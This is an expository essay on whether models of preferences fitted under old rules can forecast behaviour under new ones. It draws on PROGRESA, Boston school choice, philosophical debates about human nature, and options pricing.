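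The forecast also depends on the assumption that a peso from a grant has the same effect as a peso of lost wages. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2009), in *Education Choices in Mexico*, tested this with a different model and data on boys from the same programme. They included data from families who were receiving grants, so they could estimate the two effects separately. In their model, a peso of grant counted for three to four times as much as a peso of wages, and cutting children's wages by an amount similar to the average grant would have raised attendance by only about 2 per cent.

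Attanasio and colleagues point out that money may be worth more to a family when a child is in school. If so, the families' preferences need not have changed, but researchers could not have inferred them from wages alone. It could also matter that the government paid the mother, or that families took the grant as a sign that school was important. These explanations have different implications for other programmes, such as one that paid fathers.

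The result makes Todd and Wolpin's error for boys more puzzling. If grants have more effect than wages, a forecast based on wages should be too low, but theirs was too high. The two models differ in many ways, including whether parents also decide how many children to have, so we can't trace the error to a single assumption.

Todd and Wolpin estimated their model without data on what families did once they were receiving grants, as they explain in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006), the published version of the study. They did not, however, publish a forecast before the programme began. Withholding data is a good safeguard, but a weaker one than publishing first, because researchers can still try several models before they report one.

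### School choice in Boston

Pathak and Shi published their forecasts first. Until 2013, Boston divided its elementary schools into three large zones, and families ranked schools in their own zone, plus a few others. To reduce travel, the city then gave each family a shorter list, mostly of schools close to home. A typical applicant to K1, the first of the two main entry grades, kept nine schools, lost sixteen and gained two or three.

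In January 2014, before families submitted their choices under the new system, Pathak and Shi published forecasts based on choices under the old one. Boston's method of assigning places gives families no reason to misreport their preferences, and the city told parents so. The researchers therefore did not have to guess what families believed about their chances at each school, which is a common source of error.

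For comparison, Pathak and Shi used a simple rule that required no estimation. They assumed that children would stay at their current school or join a sibling if they could, and that other families would choose the school with the best official rating, then the nearest. The rule also gave children learning English priority for suitable programmes. One forecast was of each neighbourhood's access to good schools, meaning the chance that a child there could get into one. The table gives the combined error across fourteen neighbourhoods for K1 and the following grade, K2.

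| Forecast of access to good schools | Error, K1 | Error, K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, predicted applicants | 26% | 13% |
| Logit model, predicted applicants | 13% | 15% |
| Simple rule, actual applicants | 22% | 22% |
| Logit model, actual applicants | 5% | 12% |
| Logit model refitted after the reform, actual applicants | 7% | 13% |

In the original forecasts, the logit model was much better than the simple rule for K1 but slightly worse for K2. Access depends on how many other children want the same places, so Pathak and Shi also had to predict who would apply. When they replaced the predicted applicants with the actual ones, the logit model did better than the simple rule in both grades. The simple rule did worse in K2 with the correct applicants, which means that its errors in predicting choices had been cancelling out the errors in predicting applicants.

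Refitting the logit model to choices made after the reform did not improve the forecasts. In Pearl and Bareinboim's diagrams, the mix of applicants needed a marker, but families' choices given their characteristics and their list of schools apparently did not. The estimated preferences differed between the two years by more than chance would explain, but not by enough to matter for these forecasts.

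Pathak and Shi traced the errors in applicant numbers to three causes. They had misunderstood how the city recorded children moving up a grade, fewer new families applied than in earlier years, and another office had changed the language test for English learners. These causes have little to do with what families want from a school, but together they could have affected the city's decision. Pathak and Shi compared eight possible plans on three outcomes in every neighbourhood. Using the old preference estimates instead of the new ones reversed 5 per cent of the comparisons between plans. Using predicted applicants as well raised this to 16 per cent, while the simple rule reversed nearly a third of the comparisons.

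The website for the new system also displayed each school's official rating, which could have made families care more about ratings. For K1, the share of families who put a top-rated school first was no higher than the model predicted, and for K2 it differed from the prediction by only a few percentage points.

The model could not reliably predict what each family would do. Even with the correct applicants, it got the first choice wrong for 54 per cent of children in K1, compared with 59 per cent for the simple rule and 93 per cent for random guessing. Its advantage was larger when it predicted the share of families in each neighbourhood who chose each school.

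### How new were the rules?

Boston is the best evidence of the three that preferences can stay much the same when the rules change. But the reform mostly removed options. Of the schools that families ranked first under the new system, 93 per cent in K1 and 95 per cent in K2 had also been open to them under the old one. As we saw, forecasts of choices after options are removed do not depend on which of the fitting reward functions is right, as long as the logit formula holds. The Boston model could therefore forecast choices well without distinguishing between families' possible motives.

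BART was a new option, but commuters already knew most of the features used to model it. PROGRESA comes closest to a rule with no precedent, because nobody had paid these families for school attendance before. Its results were also the most mixed, and its forecast worked only by treating the grant as a change in an existing variable, the child's wage.

Todd and Wolpin describe another change in financial incentives. A firm's pension plan encouraged employees to stay until 55 and leave before 65, and in 1982 the firm offered a bonus to employees over 55 who retired. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1992) found that a model of employees' preferences, fitted to data from before the offer, forecast the effect of the bonus better than a statistical model without preferences.

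Models that leave out preferences can predict poorly when a policy rearranges people instead of changing prices. Carrell, Sacerdote and West (2014), whose work Pathak and Shi summarise, measured how students' results varied with the classmates they happened to have. They then used these estimates to form groups that should have raised achievement, but the estimates were a poor guide to what the new groups did. Preference models have also failed. Peters (2006) found that simulations of airline mergers predicted ticket prices after the mergers poorly, though the error may not come from how the simulations modelled travellers' preferences, since prices also depend on what airlines do.

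All three main tests also measured behaviour within about two years of the change. They could detect state-dependent preferences, but not preferences that people acquire over decades, like East Germans' support for state provision.

None of these cases involved a rule likely to turn a moral obligation into a purchase, as the Haifa fine for late pick-ups may have done. An analyst who had estimated parents' response to prices from other charges would have predicted fewer late pick-ups, but the number doubled. For a proper test, the analyst would have to publish that forecast before a centre introduced its first fine, and ask parents before and after the change what they thought the manager would do if they were late. Their answers would help separate a change in beliefs from a change in motives.

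## Arguments for and against a fixed human nature

Few institutions get a test like the one in Boston, so people who need to predict behaviour under an untried rule often rely on beliefs about what all humans are like. If human nature is fixed, they reason, a model of people under the old rules should still hold under the new ones.

Philosophers still disagree about whether that belief is right and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature*, even about whether the expression "human nature" refers to anything. The answer also depends on what is supposed to be fixed. It could be a psychological mechanism, which turns people's circumstances into feelings, wants and actions, or it could be the parameters of a preference model, such as the 20 euros commuters would pay to save an hour. Everybody might share the mechanism while the parameters differ from town to town.

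### Hume's uniform motives

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, a work of 1748, wanted to show that human actions are as regular as physical events. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. We can infer one event from another only because we have regularly found events of those two kinds together.
2. Everybody infers actions from motives and relies on the result. An artisan takes his goods to market expecting to find buyers, and a prisoner would sooner work on the stone and iron of his cell than on his gaoler's resolve.
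3. These inferences mostly succeed, so the same motives must regularly lead to the same actions.
4. Where conduct does vary, the cause is custom, education, character or some circumstance that we have overlooked.

Hume concluded that human nature is the same in all nations and ages. He thought a reader who wanted to know the inclinations of the Greeks and Romans could study the French and English and not go far wrong.

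Hume listed ambition, avarice, self-love, vanity, friendship, generosity and public spirit as the sources of all human action, but added that societies contain them "mixed in various degrees". A preference model's parameters estimate those degrees, so Hume's claim does not imply that a model fitted to one society will work in another. Even if Romans and Englishmen had all seven passions, a model fitted to the English could still fail badly in Rome because it gave avarice too much weight.

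Hume also thought that institutions do much to shape people. He wrote that custom and education mould the mind from infancy into a fixed character, and that politics could not be a science unless laws and forms of government had a uniform influence on society. Bowles, who thinks that institutions shape preferences, could agree with both statements. The constant human nature Hume described includes the way people respond to their upbringing, so it is compatible with different upbringings producing different preferences.

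The fourth step is the weakest, because if Hume can always appeal to an unseen cause, no behaviour could count against him. He compared puzzling behaviour to a stopped watch. A peasant says that the watch doesn't usually go right, but a watchmaker knows that something, perhaps a grain of dust, is blocking the works. The watchmaker can open the case and find the dust, but we often can't find the hidden cause of a person's behaviour. Hume allowed that people sometimes can't explain even their own actions, but he insisted that the motives underneath may still be uniform.

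Hume would also have called a traveller a liar for describing a people with no avarice, ambition or desire for revenge, as if he had told of centaurs and dragons. That is reasonable for so extreme a claim, but anyone who rejects reports of unfamiliar motives because they are unfamiliar will never accept evidence against a uniform human nature. Such a sceptic would presumably have dismissed the finding from the fifteen-society games that some people refused over-generous offers.

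In another of Hume's examples, a man leaves a purse full of gold on the pavement at Charing Cross at noon. Hume thought the man might as well expect it to fly away as to find it untouched. The prediction seems safe for a London street full of strangers, but less so for a village where everyone knows whose purse it is. Hume says that our certainty should be in proportion to our experience of how people behave "in such particular situations". That is good advice for applying findings from one setting to another, but it gives little support to forecasts of behaviour under a rule that nobody has lived under.

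### Marx on Feuerbach and Bentham

The German philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach traced religion to the human essence. In the sixth of his *Theses On Feuerbach*, a set of eleven notes from 1845, Karl Marx replied that this essence is in reality "the ensemble of the social relations", not something inside each separate individual. In the seventh, he added that religious feeling is itself a social product and that the individual Feuerbach analysed belongs to a particular form of society.

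This can be read as an argument about inference. Feuerbach observed people who had grown up in one kind of society, found a feeling in them, and attributed it to human nature, ignoring the history that had produced it. But if their society produced the feeling, observing them gives no reason to expect it in people who live differently.

More than twenty years later, Marx made a similar complaint in *Capital Volume One* about the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who judged actions and institutions by their usefulness. Marx wrote in a footnote that we must study the nature of dogs to know what is useful for a dog. For people, we must study human nature in general and then human nature as each historical epoch has modified it. He accused Bentham of doing neither, and of instead taking the modern shopkeeper, especially the English one, as the normal man and judging the past, present and future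 by that standard.

In terms of preference models, Marx's complaint is that Bentham estimated his parameters from shopkeepers and applied them to everyone. The estimates may still have been right for shopkeepers. Marx also seems to assume that there is a general human nature, since he thinks each epoch modifies it.

Readers of Marx disagree about whether he believed in a fixed human nature. In *Marxism and Humanism*, the French philosopher Louis Althusser (1964) argued that Marx broke in 1845 with every theory that based history and politics on an essence of man. Althusser read Marx's sixth thesis on Feuerbach as rejecting the assumptions that there is a universal human essence and that each individual possesses it. In his view, Marx replaced these assumptions with concepts that describe societies, such as the forces and relations of production. Althusser thought this also ruled out economic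 man, the individual with definite faculties and needs from whom classical economists began. An analyst who accepted his view would think preference models are wrong to start from the individual.

The best-known reply is *Marx and Human Nature* by the political theorist Norman Geras (2016), first published in 1983. Geras uses "human nature" for the constant characteristics of human beings and "the nature of man" for their whole character in a given society. Marx's sixth thesis on Feuerbach could then mean that social relations condition people's character, that people's character shows itself in their social relations, or that social relations completely determine people's character. Only the third reading rules out a human nature.

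Geras rules out that reading with evidence from *The German Ideology*, which Marx and Engels began a few months after Marx wrote the theses. In a sentence much like the sixth thesis, they write that what individuals are coincides with what they produce and how they produce it. But just before this, they name the physical organisation of human individuals as the first fact that a historian must establish. They say that people have a history because their bodies make it necessary for them to produce their means of life. Elsewhere in the book, they describe workers who cannot satisfy needs that come directly from their human nature. Geras argues that if human nature helps to explain why people have social relations of production at all, those relations cannot wholly determine what people are.

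This is a convincing account of what Marx thought, and the footnote on Bentham supports it, since Marx published that footnote long after his supposed break. Althusser's position is stronger as a point about explanation. The universal need for food cannot explain why one society has serfs and another has wage labourers, because something constant cannot by itself account for a difference. Geras can accept this, as he agrees that Marx attributed much of the variety in human character to changing relations of production.

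Those who think Marx kept a theory of human nature also disagree about what it contained. Blackledge (2008), in *How humans make themselves*, describes an objection to Geras from the philosopher Sean Sayers. Sayers accepts that all humans share some needs but denies that we can separate them in practice from historically developed desires. He says that even hunger always takes a social form, and he relies on Marx's remark in *Capital* that people change their own nature as they work on the world around them.

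Byron (2016), in *Essence and Alienation*, excludes hunger from human nature for another reason. He reserves the term for what distinguishes humans from other animals, which he takes Marx to identify as free, creative production. Marx observed that even the worst architect, unlike the best bee, imagines a building before putting it up. To reconcile this permanent capacity with the remark that Sayers relies on, Byron points out that Marx wrote there of changing our "nature", not our "human nature", but one missing adjective is weak evidence for that distinction.

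None of these versions would give an analyst a parameter to carry from one economy to another. Shared hunger doesn't tell us how much bread people will give up for an hour's rest, and a capacity to plan buildings tells us even less. (Keeping a shop also requires property and money, so some of what Bentham's normal man did was possible only under certain rules.)

### Geertz and the need for culture

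Marx's phrase about human nature "in general" suggests a common core that history then modifies. The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz (1966), in *The Impact of the Concept of Culture on the Concept of Man*, denied that this core could exist without culture. He argued that our ancestors were making tools and passing on skills while their brains were much smaller than ours, so most brain growth happened in creatures that already had the beginnings of culture. Their brains therefore came to depend on culture to guide behaviour.

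Beavers can build dams without being taught, but human builders need plans, techniques and usually a view of what the structure is for, all of which come from other people. Geertz inferred that a person without any culture would barely be able to function, rather than being a natural human with the local customs removed. He added that people become human by growing up in a particular culture, such as Javanese or Italian, rather than by acquiring culture in general. In his view, they start with the potential for many kinds of life but live only one.

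Geertz also doubted that lists of universals, such as religion, marriage and property, are very informative. If "religion" covers both Aztec human sacrifice and Zuni rain dances, knowing that a people has a religion hardly helps us predict what they will do.

Geertz's argument about evolution is strong, but it doesn't show how much people differ between cultures. All humans might need to learn a language and still use similar mental abilities to learn it. Similarly, they might need to learn what to want but learn rather similar wants, because every society has to raise children and divide up food. Someone who accepts Geertz's argument should expect culture to influence every preference parameter, but would still need to measure whether a particular parameter varies between cultures.

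### Tooby and Cosmides on shared mechanisms

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (1992), two founders of evolutionary psychology, treated Geertz as a leading example of the view they opposed. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, they argued that differences between cultures are what we should expect if everybody has the same evolved mechanisms. Skin, for comparison, thickens wherever something keeps rubbing it, so the same mechanism gives a guitarist hard fingertips and someone who walks barefoot hard soles.

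They argue from genetics that complex mechanisms are universal. Such a mechanism depends on many genes working together, and sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. If a mechanism needed 20 particular gene variants, and 90 per cent of people carried each one independently, only about 12 per cent would have all 20. For the mechanism to work reliably, nearly everybody must have nearly all the variants it needs.

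To show how much behaviour could vary even with a fixed human nature, Tooby and Cosmides imagined that aliens had replaced every human with a jukebox. Every jukebox has the same large collection of songs and chooses which to play based on its location and the date. Neighbouring jukeboxes therefore play the same song, distant groups play different ones, and a jukebox switches songs when someone moves it. This pattern looks like culture to an observer, even though the jukeboxes have learned nothing from each other.

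Tooby and Cosmides did not deny that people learn from one another, but some differences between groups may arise because identical minds respond to different circumstances. In a companion chapter, they discussed field research on the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, who share hunted meat widely but share gathered plants much less. Luck matters more in hunting, so a hunter who shares his catch today protects himself against coming home with nothing tomorrow. A group that lived mainly by hunting could therefore look more generous than a group of gatherers, even if their minds were the same.

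The genetic argument applies to whether people share complex mechanisms, not to how strong those mechanisms are in each person. Nearly everyone has lungs, but lung capacity varies, partly for genetic reasons. Similarly, everyone might have a mechanism for weighing present rewards against future ones, yet some people might be far more patient than others under identical conditions. Stigler and Becker treated underlying tastes as fixed, a much stronger claim than this argument supports.

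### Hull, Machery and variation within the species

All of these writers assume that human beings share certain traits. Biologists have a general reason to be suspicious of defining a species by such traits. Philosophy Talk's *Nature vs. Nurture* gives the example of walking on two legs. If that made a creature human, members of the Ulas family in Turkey, who walk on all fours, would not be human, and chickens might be. If rationality were the test, infants would fail it. The biologist Ernst Mayr used the term "typological thinking" for defining a species by a set of required traits.

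David Hull (1986), a philosopher of biology, argued in *On Human Nature* that no trait is essential to being human. Natural selection works only on populations whose members differ, so variation is a normal condition of a species and not a departure from its true type. A trait that every human has today could be missing from some humans later, and other species may have it too. Biologists assign organisms to species by ancestry, so a child is human because its parents are, whatever traits it lacks.

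Hull's argument refutes the idea of a human essence, but a forecaster can manage without one. An insurer can predict how many drivers will make a claim as long as the frequency of claims stays reasonably steady, even if drivers share no defining trait. Hull's argument does mean, however, that we cannot infer that somebody has a certain preference from the fact that she is human.

In *A Plea for Human Nature*, Edouard Machery (2008) accepted much of this and proposed a more modest definition. He suggested that human nature is the set of properties that humans tend to have as a result of the evolution of their species. Walking on two legs qualifies, even though some people can't walk and birds also have two legs. The definition excludes the belief that water is wet, which nearly everyone holds, because people learn it from experience.

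Critics have raised three main objections. The first is that the definition excludes traits found in only some humans, even if those traits evolved. Blood groups and many differences between the sexes have an evolutionary history, just as two-legged walking does. Machery can reply that he uses "human nature" to mean what people have in common, but then it leaves out evolved differences that a forecaster may need to know about.

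The line between evolution and learning is also hard to draw. People learn to cook from one another, and cooking has probably influenced the evolution of human teeth and digestion. Tim Lewens (2012) argued in *Human Nature* that biology supports only a very permissive notion of human nature, one that includes all the reliable dispositions of the species. On that view, many learned habits would be part of human nature.

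Philosophers once appealed to human nature to explain what people do, but a list of common traits seems only to describe their behaviour. Human nature still explains a little under Machery's definition, because including a trait in the list means denying that people have it purely through social learning.

Even if Machery can answer all three, his list is a poor guide to which parts of a preference model will transfer. An evolved trait may change readily under new rules, as skin forms calluses when someone takes up the guitar, while a learned trait may survive almost any reform. For example, almost everyone in a modern economy has learned that money buys things, and a planner can still count on this after introducing a toll.

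### A shared concern for fairness

To see how a shared mechanism can produce different preferences, suppose that people everywhere feel uneasy about giving someone less than a fair share, and that the unease grows faster the further they fall short. A villager has 100 euros to divide with a stranger, who cannot refuse her offer. To her, a gift of g euros (up to the fair share) is worth

(100 − g) − c(f − g)²

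where f is the amount she thinks the stranger ought to get and c is the strength of her concern. Each extra euro she gives costs her 1 and reduces her unease by about 2c(f − g). She stops when the two are equal, which happens at a gift of

g = f − 1/(2c)

In both villages, c is 0.05. People in the first village think half is fair (f = 50), so they give 40 euros. People in the second think a stranger should get 30 (f = 30), so they give 20. An analyst who measured gifts in the first village and assumed that everybody is equally generous would predict gifts of 40 euros in the second, twice the actual amount. The prediction would be wrong even though people in both villages have the same mechanism and care equally about fairness.

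It would be just as wrong to take the gap between 40 and 20 as proof that fairness matters less in the second village, or not at all. A gift of 20 is also what we would see if people there thought half was fair but cared only a third as much about it (f = 50 and c = 1/60). To find out which is right, a researcher could double every euro that people give, so that each euro the stranger receives costs the giver only 50 cents. The amount received becomes f − 1/(4c). If people in the second village have a lower standard, the stranger will get 25 euros, and if they have a weaker concern, 35. (This assumes that the doubling doesn't change what people consider fair, which it might.)

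Either result is compatible with a shared mechanism. If we may choose new values of f and c for every village, we can match any average gift between 0 and 100, so the claim that people share a concern for fairness predicts nothing about the average. The claim becomes testable once somebody restricts these values in advance. For example, if c is 0.05 everywhere, doubling should add 5 euros to what the stranger gets in every village where people give something. A result of 35 in the second village would refute the claim that c is 0.05 everywhere, but not the broader claim that everybody feels the same kind of unease.

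An analyst who knows the mechanism can therefore make better use of data from elsewhere. She could take c from the first village, ask people in the second what they consider a fair share, and predict a gift of 20 without seeing anyone there give money away. This would work only if c is the same in both villages and people answer honestly.

Predicting what happens under a new rule is harder, because the rule may change f. Suppose everybody in both villages thinks a stranger should get 50 when the money came by luck and 30 when the giver worked for it. The villages differ only because people in the second one usually work for what they have. Tooby and Cosmides favoured this kind of explanation. It implies that if people in the second village started receiving lottery winnings instead of wages, they would give 40 at once. If they instead learned the lower standard by growing up there, as Geertz's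 view suggests, they might go on giving 20 for years.

In the terms of the earlier sections, the immediate change would be state-dependent and the learned standard would be endogenous. Average gifts in the two villages fit both explanations equally well, and only a change in people's circumstances would distinguish them. There is some evidence for each. Offers in the experiment by Hoffman and colleagues depended on how the researchers presented the division, while East Germans' support for redistribution outlasted the Communist state by decades. Someone forecasting how a new rule will affect what people consider fair has to estimate how fast their standard will change, and a mechanism common to all humans could be compatible with a change that takes a minute or a generation.

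## Regularities that depend on social arrangements

Even if everybody had the same evolved mechanisms and tastes, many regularities in behaviour could still be specific to certain societies. For example, people vote only in societies that hold elections.

### Acts that exist only through rules

The philosopher Peter Winch argued in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958) that we cannot understand an act such as voting apart from the rules behind it. In *Winch's Double-Edged Idea* (2000), Philip Pettit quotes his example of a person, N, who votes in a parliamentary election. To do this, N has to live in a society with a parliament and a government that stand in a certain relation to each other. In Pettit's reconstruction, a person who acts meaningfully has a reason for what she does, or can at least recognise its sense, such as what it commits her to. She can do so only if she thinks of the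 act in terms of certain rules. Someone who had never heard of a parliament could not be choosing a government when she put a cross on a slip of paper.

In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor compared studying people to interpreting an unclear text. We can see a hand go up, but we need to know the local practices to tell whether it is a vote, a bid or a greeting. Similarly, to bargain, people have to see themselves as separate parties who are free to agree or walk away. Taylor thought that villagers in traditional Japan, who highly valued unanimous decisions, had no practice of bargaining. He also argued that people's ability to invent new concepts and live by them limits forecasting, because a forecaster who could fully describe such a concept in advance would already have invented it.

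The American philosopher John Searle's distinction between regulative and constitutive rules helps to show which acts this argument covers. Regulative rules govern an activity that could exist without them, as table manners govern eating, while constitutive rules create the activity. Without the rules of chess, two people could push pieces of wood around a board, but neither could checkmate the other. Constitutive rules often make one thing count as another, as when a cross on a ballot paper counts as a vote.

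A new speed limit is regulative because it governs an activity that already existed, so a model fitted to people's earlier driving at least describes the right activity. If a reform changes constitutive rules, the options in the old model may no longer exist. Some reforms regulate an existing activity and also create a new one. The day-care managers in Haifa introduced their fine to regulate late pick-ups, but if parents treated it as a price, it also created the act of buying an extra half-hour of care.

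### What carries over from a vote or a bid

Suppose 60 per cent of a town's voters choose a candidate for mayor who promises cheaper water. The logit formula puts her advantage at ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. An analyst wants to use this figure in a village where nobody votes and the elders talk until they all agree. The wish for cheaper water might transfer to the village, but a preference for one vote over another can't, because the villagers have neither option.

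But the analyst cannot tell from the votes how strong that wish is. The 0.4 could come from the promise about water, from loyalty to a party or from dislike of the other candidate, and the last two may have no counterpart in the village. The villagers also have to speak in front of the elders, whereas the townspeople voted in secret. Suppose the whole 0.4 was about water, and that having to disagree openly makes speaking up worth 1 less to a villager. Speaking up is then worth 0.6 less than staying silent, and only about 35 per cent of villagers will do it. Reluctance to disagree openly does not affect a secret ballot, so the analyst could not measure it from any number of elections.

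Some aims also depend on the institution. A politician may want to be elected, and a citizen may vote because she thinks voters have a duty to turn out. We could describe these aims more broadly, as a desire for status or a sense of duty, which villagers may well share, but we would then know much less about what either person would do in the village.

With bids, the aim is easier to separate from the act. A collector would pay at most 100 euros for a print. Everyone bids in secret, the highest bidder wins, and the winner pays what she bid. If each rival's limit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200 euros, and the rivals reason as she does, her most profitable bid is

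b = v(n − 1)/n

where v is her limit and n is the number of bidders. She should bid 50 euros against one rival and 80 against four. If the winner pays only the second-highest bid, she should bid the full 100, however many rivals she has.

An analyst who recorded only that she bids 50 euros for such prints would be wrong as soon as more bidders arrived or the auction house changed its rules. One who inferred the limit of 100 could forecast her bid in all three cases. (The forecasts assume that she can work out the best bid and cares only about profit. In laboratory auctions where winners pay their own bids, people usually bid more than this theory predicts.)

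Bids exist only through rules, yet a single theory can cover several sets of rules. This fits Pettit's assessment of Winch. Pettit finds one set of Winch's claims persuasive but thinks that none of his claims about how to understand the regularities and institutions of a whole society is well established. Winch and Taylor show that a forecaster has to know what people in the new setting think they are doing, but what was learned under the old rules may still help.

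### Findings that pass with their period

Winch and Taylor's argument concerns what people can do under a given set of rules. The psychologist Kenneth Gergen (1973), in *Social Psychology as History*, argued that findings about people also go out of date. Social psychologists study behaviour that changes markedly over time, whereas physicists can generalise because falling bodies behave the same way in any place or period. Gergen therefore thought that social psychologists were mainly writing the history of their own period.

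One of his reasons is that social psychologists' theories rest mostly on dispositions that people acquire and that change with the culture. For example, the factors that predicted political activism early in the Vietnam War differed from those that predicted it later.

Gergen's other reason is that publishing a finding can change the behaviour it describes. In several experiments, groups made riskier decisions after discussing them. Researchers took care not to tell participants about this effect, since people who know of it may correct for it. Gergen pointed out that if everybody learned of it, the effect might vanish. Similarly, women who read that women are easier to persuade than men might resist persuasion until the difference disappeared or reversed.

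He offers these as possibilities, not as measured changes, and not all of them would involve a change in preferences. Another of his examples is the finding that people are less likely to help someone in trouble when there are many witnesses. A passer-by who has read this may step forward because she no longer expects anyone else to. She already wanted the victim to get help, and only her belief about the others has changed. The woman who resists persuasion in order to defy a stereotype, however, seems to have acquired a new aim. A preference model that included beliefs might still predict behaviour after the findings were published in the first case, but not in the second.

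Barry Schlenker, another American psychologist, replied in 1974 that Gergen's examples were specific findings, which anyone would expect to vary, rather than theories. He suggested that more abstract principles might hold in every period, including those governing how people compare themselves with others and how they exchange favours and goods. For example, people may once have compared their houses with their neighbours' and may now compare their holiday photographs with those of strangers, but they still judge themselves by comparison.

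Gergen answered that principles this abstract predict nothing. In *Social Psychology, Science And History* (1976), he added that people have to decide after the event whether a behaviour fits the principle, and that social life is complex enough to support almost any principle. A theorist can handle exceptions by adding conditions, such as "if the culture values modesty", but a theory that keeps acquiring conditions eventually becomes untestable.

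He is right about social comparison, since the principle doesn't specify whom people will compare themselves with or how they will respond to the result. But an abstract principle can still make definite predictions. The auction formula applies to any number of bidders and any object for sale, yet it predicted bids of 50 and 80 euros before anyone had made them, because it includes a step from a description of the rules to a particular action. Schlenker's principles would need a similar step before anyone could use them to forecast behaviour in another period.

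### Capacities and arrangements

In *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, a chapter of *The Dappled World*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright (1999) gives a general account of how something stable can produce unstable regularities. She calls the stable thing a capacity. For instance, one mass has the capacity to attract another, but how either moves also depends on what else is acting on them.

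Regular behaviour requires parts with stable enough capacities, in a fixed enough arrangement, operating repeatedly without interference. Cartwright calls such an arrangement a nomological machine, because it generates laws, and calls protection from interference shielding. The sun and a single planet form such a machine, and the planet moves in an ellipse as long as no other large body pulls on it. Gravity was working as before when Uranus strayed from its predicted path, but the shielding was incomplete, and astronomers who looked for another body found Neptune.

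Cartwright's economic example is the economist Francis Edgeworth's finding that a tax on a good can lower its price, although we expect taxes to raise prices. Cartwright uses a model by Harold Hotelling in which competing firms sell two goods. The tax's effect on price depends on how the goods interact, both for buyers and for producers.

For example, suppose bakers sell white and brown bread. Each extra thousand white loaves on sale lowers the price that customers will pay for a white loaf by 1 cent, and each extra thousand brown loaves lowers it by 0.9 cents, because customers readily switch. Both breads are baked in the same limited oven space. The government then taxes white bread at 10 cents a loaf. With one set of made-up cost and demand curves, bakers produce 9,100 fewer white loaves and use the spare oven space to bake 11,600 more brown ones. The drop in white loaves raises the price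 of white bread by 9.1 cents, but the extra brown loaves lower it by 10.4 cents, so a white loaf ends up 1.3 cents cheaper. If bakers made only white bread, with the same curves for it, the tax would raise its price by about 3 cents.

Customers' tastes and bakers' skills are the same in both arrangements, but a tax on white bread raises its price in only one of them. Cartwright would say that the tax exercises the same capacity in both. We can therefore apply what we know about a capacity to a new arrangement, but only by working out what it does there.

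In these terms, Haavelmo's relation between a car's throttle and its speed is a regularity, and commuters' dislike of losing time may be a capacity. Laboratory games such as those Henrich's group ran are also machines, because people play once and anonymously, which shields their choices from the effects of reputation and family ties.

### How would we know a capacity?

The main difficulty, which Cartwright herself raises in a reply to the philosopher Julian Reiss, is knowing whether what we measure is a capacity. A number may instead be stable because of the social arrangement. For example, two towns could share the same value of time only because they have the same kind of toll.

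Cartwright's comparison between physics and everyday life suggests that preferences are a hard case. Physicists can establish that a body is charged without watching it repel another body. Cartwright says she is irritable, but nobody can point to a feature that shows this apart from the occasions when she gets irritated. Preferences look more like irritability than charge, since we infer them from the behaviour we want them to explain. Glennan (1997), who criticises Cartwright's analysis, argues that individuals can exercise capacities only in certain contexts, and that we can usually explain a capacity by the structure of whatever has it. Nobody has yet identified such a structure for a person's willingness to pay for time.

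Physicists also have a rule for combining capacities. They add forces according to their strength and direction. Economists often add influences in a similar way, for example when they assume separability. If an incentive weakens people's other motives, adding the influences gives the wrong result. We might then conclude either that moral motives have no stable strength, or that they do but combine with incentives by another rule, such as the one Bowles and Polanía-Reyes proposed for crowding out.

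Sometimes we can't observe the parts separately. A higher price leads firms to supply more and customers to buy less, but we only ever observe the two effects together. Cartwright notes that it doesn't even make sense to imagine one of them operating alone. The analyst who tried to separate honesty from the wish for promotion had a milder version of this problem, because the company could offer the better job without asking for a report.

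Cartwright considers the more sweeping objection that, if all our evidence for capacities comes from behaviour, we could apparently describe the behaviour without them. She replies that nobody has a record of behaviour that doesn't already involve capacities. We experience the world as full of things that relieve headaches, hurt or get in the way, and a description without any of this would be a philosopher's construction. This is a good defence of talking about capacities in general, but an analyst can't use it to decide whether 20 euros an hour is one. Cartwright doesn't assume that such figures usually are. Many methods in social science work only if there are stable capacities to find, and she considers the record of those methods mixed at best.

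### The Chicago options exchange

One regularity in finance seems to have appeared and then broken down within about fifteen years. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price by a certain date. The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in 1973, the same year Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost.

The formula relies on a trader being able to copy an option using shares and borrowed money. For example, a share might cost 100 euros today and be worth either 120 or 90 in a month. An option to buy it for 100 would then be worth 20 or nothing. To copy the option, the trader borrows 60 euros, at no interest for simplicity, and buys two-thirds of a share. After a month these two-thirds are worth 80 or 60, and repaying the loan leaves 20 or nothing, the same as the option. The copy costs 66.67 − 60, or 6.67 euros, so the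 option should cost the same. If the option sells for 8, a trader can sell it, buy the copy and keep 1.33 whatever happens to the share.

Black and Scholes extended this reasoning to share prices that move continuously. The result holds however much anyone dislikes risk, because the copy removes the risk, but it depends on an arrangement in which traders can borrow freely and buy and sell at almost no cost. If making the trade above cost 2 euros, nobody would make it, and the option could go on selling for 8 euros.

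When the exchange opened, these conditions did not hold, and prices were often far from those the formula predicted. Over the following years they moved much closer. By 1987 the economist Stephen Ross could call option pricing theory the most successful in all of economics at explaining data (quoted in MacKenzie 2003, *An Equation and Its Worlds*).

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, argue that the theory succeeded because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate and because traders used it for arbitrage, not because it discovered a pattern that was already there. Arbitrage trades, like the one above, profit from a gap between two prices. Black sold sheets of theoretical prices, which traders carried on to the floor to see which options were overpriced and which were underpriced. By selling the overpriced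 options and buying the underpriced ones, they pushed prices towards the figures on the sheets. Publication seems to have made the theory more accurate because traders could profit by acting on it, whereas Gergen expected publication to undermine findings.

The sociologist Kieran Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, warns that this claim can become too easy to satisfy. People produce every market by acting together, so in a weak sense they "perform" all of economics. MacKenzie rejects the opposite extreme, that any formula would have worked if people with enough authority had proposed it. In the example, if an authoritative formula had valued the option at 4 euros, anyone who bought it at that price and sold the copy would have made 2.67 euros at the expense of the formula's users. But as long as such trades cost 2 euros, a formula that gave 8 euros could have survived.

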